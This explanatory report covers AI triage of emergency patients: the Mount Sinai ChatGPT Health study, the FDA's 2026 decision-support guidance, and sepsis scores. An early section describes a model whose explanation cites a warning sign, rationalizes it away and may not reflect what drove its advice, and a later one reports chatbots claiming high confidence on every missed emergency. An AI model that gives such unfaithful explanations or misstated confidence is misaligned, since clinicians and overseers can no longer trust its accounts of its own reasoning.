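Ramaswamy and colleagues write that such explanations "revealed the failure mechanism," in which the model identified the warning sign and then rationalized it away. That may be what happened, but a generated explanation cannot establish it. The model may have given the patient's speech too much weight relative to the carbon dioxide, in which case the explanation is faithful but the judgment is poor. Or the model may already have favored the 24-to-48-hour option, perhaps because most asthma flares in its training data were mild, and then generated reasons that fit.

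A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so an explanation written first can influence the recommendation that follows. But one recommendation can also be more likely than the others before the model starts the explanation. The text would be the same in either case, so a reader can't tell from its order whether the explanation influenced the recommendation.

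### Testing whether the stated reason mattered

A better way to find out is to change a fact and see whether the recommendation changes. The Mount Sinai data allow a rough version of this test. The product under-triaged the asthma patient in 13 of 16 responses when it was given the carbon dioxide, peak flow and other findings, and in 15 of 16 when it was not. The findings that the explanation discussed at length therefore had little overall effect on the advice.

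For a patient with a mild sore throat, the explanations cited a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, and all 16 responses correctly advised staying at home. When the researchers left out the test results, 13 of 16 responses recommended care that was too urgent, so the stated reasons seem to have affected the advice in this case.

The comparison is imperfect because the two versions differ in several facts. The asthma findings included a reassuring one (the patient was not straining the neck muscles to breathe), which may have offset the worrying ones. A proper test would change only the carbon dioxide.

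*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also summarizes a 2026 study of the internal activity of three small open models as they triaged the Mount Sinai cases. Patterns associated with medical concepts were active while the models processed the patient's story but inactive when they produced a multiple-choice answer. The medical information could still have reached the answer in another form, and the study examined the models' answers rather than their written reasons. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a danger a model has detected will determine its choice.

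This fits the results of two studies. Afolabi and colleagues found that few written reasoning steps affected the answer. Srirag and colleagues found that their models listed late warning signs but gave them too little weight.

The explanation in the asthma case is still useful to a clinician as a list of facts. A doctor who reads that carbon dioxide is rising will send the patient to emergency care, whatever the recommendation is. But the doctor should not assume that the recommendation properly reflects a fact just because the explanation mentions it.

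A regulator learns even less about safety from reading a sample of sensible explanations. The regulator would learn more by requiring developers to change one clinically important fact at a time and report how often the recommendation changes as it should. Developers could also screen for responses that mention a danger sign but advise waiting.

### OpenAI's objection and a re-test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real-world scenarios. According to Gizmodo, the company said that follow-up questions from the user or the chatbot can change the risk assessment. Referees had raised related concerns before publication. One doubted that patients would write prompts like the study's and suggested letting the model answer freely. The researchers replied that they needed uniform prompts to isolate the effect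 of each change, and that complete, well-organized information probably made the task easier than real use.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the objection. They gave one version of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied both the wording of the case and the form of the answer. They could not include ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. Two language models converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale.

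| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's style | One of four levels | 20.8% | 84.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |

The right comparison for the 16.7% is 25%, not 52%, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies in the versions used here.

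Measured under-triage rose with free-text answers, though it should have fallen if the forced choice had caused the failures. Free text had the opposite effect in a separate experiment, which used an asthma case that language models had written under a physician's direction. Three of five models recommended emergency care in every free-text answer but in at most 24% of forced choices. The researchers concluded in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation corrects triage failures, but they now say their evidence does not support this as a general claim.

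Much of the 50% comes from advice that does not fit on a four-level scale. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up in the blood) immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check them. This was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. About 60% of all free-text answers included conditions like these. Patients may get to the hospital in time if they have a meter and follow every step, but those without a meter may not if they stop reading after "get seen today."

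The re-test also gives reason to doubt the answer key. The physician who checked the scoring, a coauthor of the paper, did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues write that "no experienced clinician would delay" such cases. If that physician is right, 28 of the 33 original errors were defensible advice. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on this disagreement, although one dissenting opinion does not overturn the judgment of three physicians working from guidelines.

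OpenAI is right that a single forced answer cannot measure how often a conversation goes wrong, but this does not show that conversations are safer. Neither study let the patient reply. The models that questioned simulated patients in Zhu and colleagues' experiment still missed many of the facts. Ramaswamy and colleagues also cite a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers both studies and concludes that the decisive test will be real-world triage, where human clinicians currently do better.

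### Newer models and a wider launch

The product has changed since the test, which ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users received in May, as better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. In OpenAI's evaluation, physicians found that its answers missed warning signs or referrals less often than answers written by other physicians with unlimited time. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began opening the health features to all US adults on July 23, with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users.

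These are substantial improvements, and the January error rates should not be applied to the current product. But OpenAI did not report an under-triage rate for emergencies or mention the Mount Sinai test in either announcement. GPT-5.6 also under-triaged more than a third of patients in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of simulated conversations. The Mount Sinai prompts are public, so anyone with access to the product could rerun the asthma case.

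With the wider launch, tests should also cover conversations in which people mention a symptom without asking how urgent it is. Someone planning a workout, for example, might mention chest pain. Among early users, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space, so OpenAI now lets people use their connected records anywhere in ChatGPT.

Failures in such conversations are hard to count, and some may become known only through lawsuits. In a Florida case described in eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

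### If a nurse saw the advice first

A nurse could turn a conditional plan into a decision. If the patient with possible ketoacidosis had no meter at home, the nurse would send the patient to the emergency department. The nurse could also listen to the asthma patient's breathing. That patient's heart rate of 102 and respiratory rate of 22 breaths a minute both exceed the limits at which nurses using the ESI are meant to reconsider a triage level. A nurse can also call back an hour later, which matters most when a condition worsens gradually.

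Much of this protection depends on what the nurse sees. Suppose the screen shows only "moderate asthma flare, speaking in full sentences, see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Every fact in that summary is accurate, but it leaves out the carbon dioxide, the peak flow, the four uses of the inhaler and the questions the chatbot never asked. A nurse with 30 summaries like this to approve has little reason to look closely at this one. A safer screen would put the patient's own words and measurements above the recommendation, along with any conditions attached to the advice and any unanswered questions. No published study seems to have measured how many errors nurses catch from summaries like these.

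Sending only doubtful cases to a nurse would take less staff time. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared chatbots with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, a British health advice service. ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies to hospital, including an ectopic pregnancy. The symptom checker missed one, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, but it told the patient to speak to a nurse, who could still have caught the error.

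That arrangement works only if the software can identify doubtful cases, and a chatbot's stated confidence is a poor way to do so. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected 1,665 confidence ratings, of which 95.6% were "high". The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and gave a "high" rating each time, so sending only lower-confidence cases to a nurse would have caught none of them.

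## The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support and time-critical care

A chatbot that tells a patient how urgent a symptom is and a tool that suggests a triage level to a nurse can run on the same model, but US law treats them differently. Software with a medical purpose is normally a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis of the advice themselves.

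The FDA revised its guidance on that exemption on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding on companies or the agency, but it shows which products the agency intends to oversee. It does not mention ESI levels, but it points toward regulating tools that suggest them, no matter how good the tools' explanations are.

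### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
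4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Criterion 1 distinguishes a single measurement from a stream of measurements. A single blood pressure reading is medical information, while the waveform from a heart tracing is a signal. The FDA says routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a pattern, but hourly oxygen and heart rate readings do. A triage tool that reads one set of vital signs therefore passes Criterion 1, but it might fail if it also rechecked patients in the waiting room every hour. That would be unfortunate, because rechecking could catch patients whom the nurse under-triaged.

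Criterion 3 covers nurses as well as doctors. The FDA takes "recommendations" to mean information and options that inform a professional's judgment. A ranked list of treatments qualifies, but a single specific diagnosis or instruction does not, although the agency now makes a partial exception for single answers.

### What the clinician must be able to review

To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers supply four kinds of information in the software or its labeling:

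- **Intended use and user.** This includes the tool's purpose, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for.
- **Inputs.** Developers should list the information the tool needs and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it must be.
- **Method, data and validation.** A plain-language account should cover the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients and whether the tool is untested or unreliable in some groups.
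- **This patient.** The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and what is unknown, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

Most of this is a model description. The information about the patient is closer to a patient-level explanation, but it also covers what data the tool lacked. For the woman with abdominal pain, a warning that nobody had recorded the date of her last period could be more useful than another sentence about her heart rate. TriageGO's on-screen reasons cannot provide that warning by themselves.

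One of the FDA's examples shows how much detail the agency expects. A hypothetical tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and published a summary of its performance. The decision is not urgent, but the tool still fails Criterion 4 because clinicians cannot tell which facts it takes from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

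The agency also asks developers to avoid information overload by first showing the details that matter most to the decision. That is sensible for a nurse who has two or three minutes, though the FDA doubts any display would be enough in an urgent case.

### Why an urgent task cannot qualify

The FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A professional who cannot review it must either ignore the tool or rely on it. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, because people have less time to consider other information, and warns of both commission and omission errors.

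A good explanation therefore does not take a time-critical tool outside the FDA's authority. It may still help the nurse, and the FDA may welcome it when reviewing the product.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. The citation is weak, but there is now better evidence from the experiments on wrong AI advice, in which clinicians often followed the advice even when they could see reasons to doubt it.

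Those experiments also show a weakness in how the FDA treats non-urgent decisions. The physicians in Pakistan had several times as long per case as a triage nurse, and wrong recommendations still misled them. Having time to review a recommendation does not ensure that a clinician reviews it well. The FDA may be more mistaken in relying on explanations for unhurried decisions than in discounting them for urgent ones.

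The rule also doesn't account for how long a tool's output takes to check. A nurse can confirm in a second that a heart rate of 120 exceeds the ESI's limit of 100. A tool that only pointed this out would be much easier to supervise than one that weighed a page of notes, yet both would support the same urgent decision.

### A triage suggestion tested against the criteria

Suppose a language model processes the triage note and one set of vital signs for the woman with abdominal pain. Its output is a suggested ESI level of 2, with the explanation that a late period, a fast heart rate and low blood pressure could mean a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. The guidance does not cover this case directly, so the results below come from applying the criteria and are not an FDA ruling.

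| Criterion | The triage tool | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Reads one set of vital signs and a written note | Met |
| 2. Medical information | Uses symptoms, history and vital signs | Met, if its medical knowledge comes from accepted sources |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Advises a nurse, but gives one specific level | Not met, though the FDA might overlook this alone |
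| 4. Independent review | Supports a decision that the nurse must make within minutes | Not met |

Under Criterion 2, the FDA expects information to come from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. This condition is hard for a general language model to meet because the model has learned from an enormous mixture of text, and its developer cannot easily show where a particular judgment came from. A system that looks up the relevant guideline section, as Wong and Wong's does in Hong Kong, can more easily show a source, but the section it displays may not be what determined its answer.

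The tool fails Criterion 4 because a nurse has to act on a possible level 2 patient at once. The rationale is medically sound and a nurse could probably follow it, but under the FDA's position that is not enough to meet the criterion.

Several of the FDA's own examples support this result. In three of them, the agency contrasts software that it intends to leave alone with a similar product for a more urgent decision:

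| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA intends to oversee as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

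The back pain example is close to triage. Both versions of the software sort patients into pathways, and the emergency version fails because a patient may need immediate treatment.

Another example is an alarm that detects stroke or sepsis from a patient's medical information. It is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. A suggested triage level of 2 is less specific because it need not name a disease, but it also indicates to a nurse that a patient may be in danger now.

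The closest match to the triage model may be a stroke algorithm that uses a radiologist's written findings and other information from admission to indicate whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke center. Both use what clinicians have recorded to recommend where the patient should go and how fast. The FDA classifies the stroke algorithm as a device.

### What changed from 2022

The FDA's previous final guidance, from September 2022, also treated software that gave a single recommendation as failing Criterion 3. The law firm Covington points out that this was awkward because developers seemed to have to offer several options even when only one was medically appropriate.

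Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a single recommendation still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. This means the software is still legally a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device requirements. Cooley describes such software as potentially "non-device", which overstates the change, because the FDA can reconsider its discretion but cannot enforce those requirements on a product that Congress exempted.

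The same change applies to risk scores. At a public town hall in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras of the agency's digital health center said that a single risk score can qualify for discretion where giving one is clinically appropriate. Nobody has defined "clinically appropriate" in this context. The three senior physicians in Lille initially disagreed about almost a quarter of their cases, which is evidence against the view that every patient has exactly one correct ESI level.

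The FDA moved the rule on urgent decisions from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. Critics had asked for something similar in a petition filed in February 2023. They argued that the FDA had misread the law by making urgency a bar under Criterion 3, and they wanted it considered under Criterion 4, which a sufficiently transparent product could meet. Alexander Friedman, who worked for Beckman Coulter when it owned TriageGO, describes their case in a white paper posted by the health technology association HIMSS (2024).

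The FDA has moved its rule on time-critical software out of its discussion of Criterion 3, and a January 29 correction removed the references to urgent decisions that were left there. Covington concludes that the agency's overall approach to such software has not changed.

The 2026 guidance gives developers some freedom in how they describe their methods. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the 2022 version recommended explaining an algorithm's "logic or methods", while the 2026 version treats this as one acceptable way to describe the general approach. This helps developers of complex AI models, whose logic is hard to state. It does little for an emergency triage tool, because neither a looser description nor enforcement discretion helps software that fails Criterion 4 because it supports urgent decisions.

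### Where "time-critical" begins

The FDA has not defined "time-critical" as a number of minutes or hours. Cooley took 24 hours as an example of a response urgent enough to make software a device, a natural reading of the cardiovascular example. But in March, Deoras told the town hall that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not always fail Criterion 4. In another of the agency's examples, software predicts hospitalization for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure. The FDA calls that decision time-critical even though the example gives no deadline.

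The most consistent reading is that the clinician's time to decide matters, not the time until the harm. A high risk of a heart attack tonight calls for immediate action, whereas staff may have several hours to consider a prediction that a stable patient will need a ward bed this evening. Deoras also said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and the guidance lists standard order sets for admission to critical care among its potentially exempt examples.

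A developer might use this to argue that triage is time-critical only for level 1 and 2 patients, since someone with a sprained ankle can safely wait. But the nurse does not know in advance which patients can wait, so the task of finding those who cannot is urgent whatever level the tool suggests. If the model wrongly suggests level 4 for the woman with abdominal pain, the nurse has as little time to check it as to check a correct suggestion of level 2, and missing the error would do more harm.

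The FDA could treat other uses of the same model in an emergency department differently. Software that reviews yesterday's triage levels for quality control does not support an urgent decision. The FDA also does not intend to enforce its requirements for software that gives a clinician a list of possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, if the software meets the remaining criteria. A model like the one Brodeur and colleagues tested might therefore avoid enforcement when a physician consults it about a stable patient, but not when a triage nurse uses it to decide who is seen first.

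### How a language model can show its basis

The guidance names AI as one possible method but does not explain how a language model could meet Criterion 4. When asked about this at the town hall, Deoras said such software may qualify if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. This answer repeats the criterion and leaves open what counts as the basis.

The word could mean the medical argument for a recommendation. The FDA's example of software for kidney failure fits this meaning because the software shows how the patient's facts match the criteria in a treatment guideline and notes any missing information. A language model could write a similar argument with citations, and a clinician with enough time could check each step against the guideline.

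It could also mean whatever actually influenced the output. The mammogram tool failed partly because clinicians could not learn the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A generated rationale may not identify those variables. On this reading, a developer would need evidence that the stated reasons are the ones that influenced the output, for example from tests that change one fact at a time.

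Relying on the medical argument alone would be risky, because an explanation like ChatGPT Health's in the asthma case could make a clinician more confident in a wrong answer.

The FDA also wants developers to list the information their software requires and to flag what is missing. TriageGO has a fixed set of inputs, so its developer can do this easily. A language model accepts whatever the note contains and can produce a fluent answer even when that is very little. Its developer would have to define a minimum set of facts for each common complaint and have separate software check for them. For a woman of childbearing age with abdominal pain, those facts would include pregnancy status and the date of her last period.

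The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing to determine whether their software meets Criterion 4, but it does not specify what kind would suffice. A useful test would insert wrong recommendations and measure how many the intended users catch in the time they normally have. Asking users whether they found the explanation clear would reveal much less.

### Whether a triage level only orders a queue

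A vendor could try to avoid the four criteria by arguing that a triage level is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment, because the nurse does not learn what is wrong with the patient and a physician decides on the treatment later. On this view, the software only puts people in order, as an appointment system does. The Cures Act separately exempts software for the administrative support of a health care facility.

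This argument is somewhat persuasive for the lower ESI levels. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in expected resources, and hospitals use the distinction partly to direct patients to the right area.

It is much weaker for levels 1 and 2, which are judgments about the patient's condition and how soon treatment must start. TriageGO derives them from the predicted risk of critical care or emergency surgery. A patient's place in the queue is part of the treatment for a bleed or a severe infection.

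The argument also creates a problem for a vendor that wants the decision support exemption, because Criterion 3 requires recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. If a triage level has nothing to do with any of these, the software cannot meet that criterion, and the vendor would have to show that the software has no medical purpose at all. That would be hard to do while advertising better detection of critically ill patients.

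The FDA's treatment of other products supports the same conclusion. It classes the stroke transfer algorithm as a device even though the output is a destination. Friedman's white paper also lists an established device type, radiological computer-aided triage and notification software, which helps prioritize scans for a radiologist to read. This software fails Criterion 1 anyway because it analyzes images, but its status as a device shows that ordering a queue can be a medical purpose.

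At the town hall, when asked about alerts, Deoras said that the law does not explicitly exempt software that generates alarms or prioritizes "patient-related information". Such software may still be exempt if it meets all four criteria. The FDA does not appear to have published a decision about ESI software, so the question is formally open, but a vendor would be unwise to rely on the queue argument alone.

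### Software that advises patients

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers does not qualify for this exemption, because Criterion 3 covers only advice to professionals. The FDA states that such software meets the definition of a device. On that basis, a chatbot that advises a patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours seems more likely to be a device than the same chatbot advising a nurse.

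In practice, patient-facing products have more leeway than this suggests. Whether software is a device depends on its intended use, so OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment matters legally as well as medically. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some device software under its separate policies on mobile medical apps and low-risk wellness products.

Covington notes that earlier drafts of the decision-support guidance proposed similar leniency for some consumer tools, but neither final version included it. The FDA planned to revise its mobile apps policy in fiscal year 2026, and Covington thought the revision might clarify the boundary between symptom checkers that the agency leaves alone and patient decision support that it regulates.

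The law is stricter about software that advises patients because no professional reviews the advice before they act on it. Yet a company can reduce its legal exposure by stating that its product has no medical purpose, even if millions of people use it to decide whether they need emergency care.

### The status of TriageGO, KATE and language models

TriageGO's makers call it clinical decision support and do not state on their product pages whether the FDA has authorized it. Beckman Coulter says on its *TriageGO* page that the tool has helped nurses triage more than 1.4 million visits. Radiometer, on its page *Clinical intelligence to support Acute and Critical Care Clinicians*, calls an intensive care product "FDA-cleared" but does not describe TriageGO that way. This suggests, but does not prove, that TriageGO has no clearance.

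Software that qualifies for the exemption needs no clearance, so a lack of clearance would not show that the company had broken any rule. Johns Hopkins and Yale both began using the tool before the FDA issued its first final guidance on the exemption. The company may also have received an unpublished answer from the agency.

Under the 2026 guidance, however, an exemption would be difficult to justify. The tool reads one set of vital signs and shows reasons for each suggestion, and both count in its favor. But it suggests a single level for an urgent decision, and one of the outcomes it predicts is emergency surgery within 12 hours. A hospital considering the tool should ask the vendor for its regulatory analysis in writing and for any reply from the FDA, since companies can formally ask the agency whether a product is a device.

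Mednition's KATE has one function that checks the ESI level and another that looks for sepsis. In November 2023, Mednition announced that KATE Sepsis had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, which covered only the sepsis function. The designation does not permit a company to sell a product, and a company can request it at any time before applying for marketing authorization, according to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page. There seems to be no public record of the FDA authorizing either function since. Bayesian Health, however, announced in May 2026 that the FDA had cleared its sepsis monitor, so it is possible for an urgent alert to get FDA clearance.

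No company appears to have announced FDA authorization of a language model for emergency triage by early December 2026. The closest products analyze medical images. The FDA has cleared software that flags nine kinds of finding on abdominal and pelvic CT scans (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). It has also cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports had only a Breakthrough designation in late November, according to the company (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

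Some generative AI products may reach patients without standard marketing authorization. Four companies (Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind) are joining an FDA pilot that lets them deploy tools this way in return for data on real-world performance, according to Yesil Science's blog post *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). None of the four appears to be entering with an emergency triage tool. If one did, hospitals would learn how often the tool under-triages only after patients had started to depend on it, which reverses the usual order.

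### What AI devices have to disclose

Criterion 4 describes what a developer should disclose to stay outside device regulation. A developer whose product is a device anyway does not have to meet it. A nurse could therefore receive less explanation from an authorized tool for urgent care than a clinic doctor receives from an exempt one. However, the FDA examines evidence of the authorized tool's performance, which the nurse has no time to do.

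The FDA's expectations for AI devices in general are mostly recommendations. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles under which makers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that labeling disclose the use of AI and describe the device's inputs, outputs, data, performance and known limitations. These documents chiefly call for a description of the model and do not give a nurse a right to know why the tool rated a particular patient as it did.

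Authorized products also carry statements that limit how clinicians should use them. Friedman collected examples, including a warning in the official description of an intensive care tool that "no therapeutic decisions should be made based solely on" its predictions. Such a warning makes clinicians responsible for the decision but doesn't help them notice a wrong prediction. Radiometer's instruction that nurses use their own judgment as the primary factor has the same limitation.

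FDA authorization is not strong evidence that a device benefits patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorized AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. A hospital that buys an authorized triage tool would still need to test it on its own patients.

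On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on possible ways to regulate medical devices based on generative AI, including language models. It covers assessing their risks, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). One idea is to require some devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical task, much as clinicians do, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). A written exam would not be enough for triage, because models that do well on complete cases can still miss what a patient has not yet mentioned.

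The paper also proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants the FDA to refine it and exclude software that is not legally a device. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in its article *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice.

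A triage model would rank high on potential harm, but its independence is harder to judge. It formally has little independence, because a nurse assigns the final triage level. But if nurses accept nearly every suggestion on a crowded night, the model has a great deal. The FDA could find out whether this happens only by measuring how often nurses correct the model's errors.

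## Two sepsis scores and the US rules on disclosing how a score works

Many hospitals use risk scores to look for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. In 2024, the FDA authorized its first AI tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from the Chicago company Prenosis. Hospitals were already using other AI tools for sepsis that the FDA had never reviewed, MedTech Dive noted. One of these was the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems had built into its health record software.

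Both scores estimate the risk of sepsis from vital signs and blood results that arrive during or after triage. They don't assign a triage level, but they could help staff find a patient whom the triage nurse rated too low. Comparing them shows what a hospital can learn about a score with and without an FDA review.

### The Epic model in Michigan

The first version of Epic's model, from 2018, is a logistic regression. It adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

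Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The researchers left out scores from after a clinician had intervened, because a warning at that point is too late to help. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

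At the cut-off the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. In all but 183 of the 843 stays with sepsis that it flagged, the patient received timely antibiotics anyway.

Epic disputed the study, saying that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital must do before using the model (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A better cut-off could have reduced the false alarms or the missed cases, but it could not have raised the AUC.

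Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about how to define sepsis, which explains more of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone are too imprecise to be clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A hospital reading the fact sheet therefore needed Epic's definition of sepsis as well as the AUC.

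The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order partly repeats the doctor's suspicion. A patient-level explanation could have shown this by listing the antibiotic order as a reason for the alert, but it would not have helped the two-thirds of septic patients who never triggered an alert.

Several groups also found that the Epic model performed poorly elsewhere, including Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), who tested it at two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

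### Version 2 and its false alarms

Epic released a second version of its sepsis score in 2022. It combines many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and a hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Epic says 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had adjusted it in this way. It outperformed the first version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cut-off at which the model identified 60% of septic patients.

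| Health system | AUC | Cut-off score for 60% sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At these cut-offs, a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could get far more alerts or missed cases than it expected.

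The results provide little evidence about patients who arrive already very ill. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. These patients, for whom good triage matters most, made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

An AUC calculated once per patient also doesn't measure the burden of repeated alerts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to judge each alert when it appears. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but only 0.62 when they evaluated every score separately. In the four-system study, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts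 to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts without making the remaining ones more accurate.

In that study, correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so there was time to act on them. The study was not designed to measure whether the model saves lives.

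### How the Sepsis ImmunoScore works

The ImmunoScore is meant for a narrower group: adults for whom a clinician suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. The clinician orders the score like a laboratory test. It gives one result, the risk that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours, and does not monitor the patient afterwards.

The software uses up to 22 inputs, according to the FDA's decision summary, which the device software firm Innolitics reproduces on its *Sepsis ImmunoScore* page. The inputs are the patient's age, six vital signs and 15 blood measurements. All six vital signs and six of the blood measurements are required, and if any of these is still missing after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result". The software estimates any other missing inputs. Two of the required blood measurements, C-reactive protein and procalcitonin, are markers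 of inflammation and infection that the study hospitals did not routinely measure, so using the score may mean ordering extra tests.

A random forest of 1,000 decision trees produces a score from 0 to 100, and fixed cut-offs divide the scores into four categories. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024), in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, report these results for 698 patients at three hospitals:

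| Category | Score | Patients | Sepsis within 24 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 12.2 | 232 | 7 (3.0%) | 0 |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 (12.7%) | 3 (1.9%) |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 (36.6%) | 24 (8.7%) |
| Very high | 87.2 or above | 33 | 23 (69.7%) | 6 (18.2%) |

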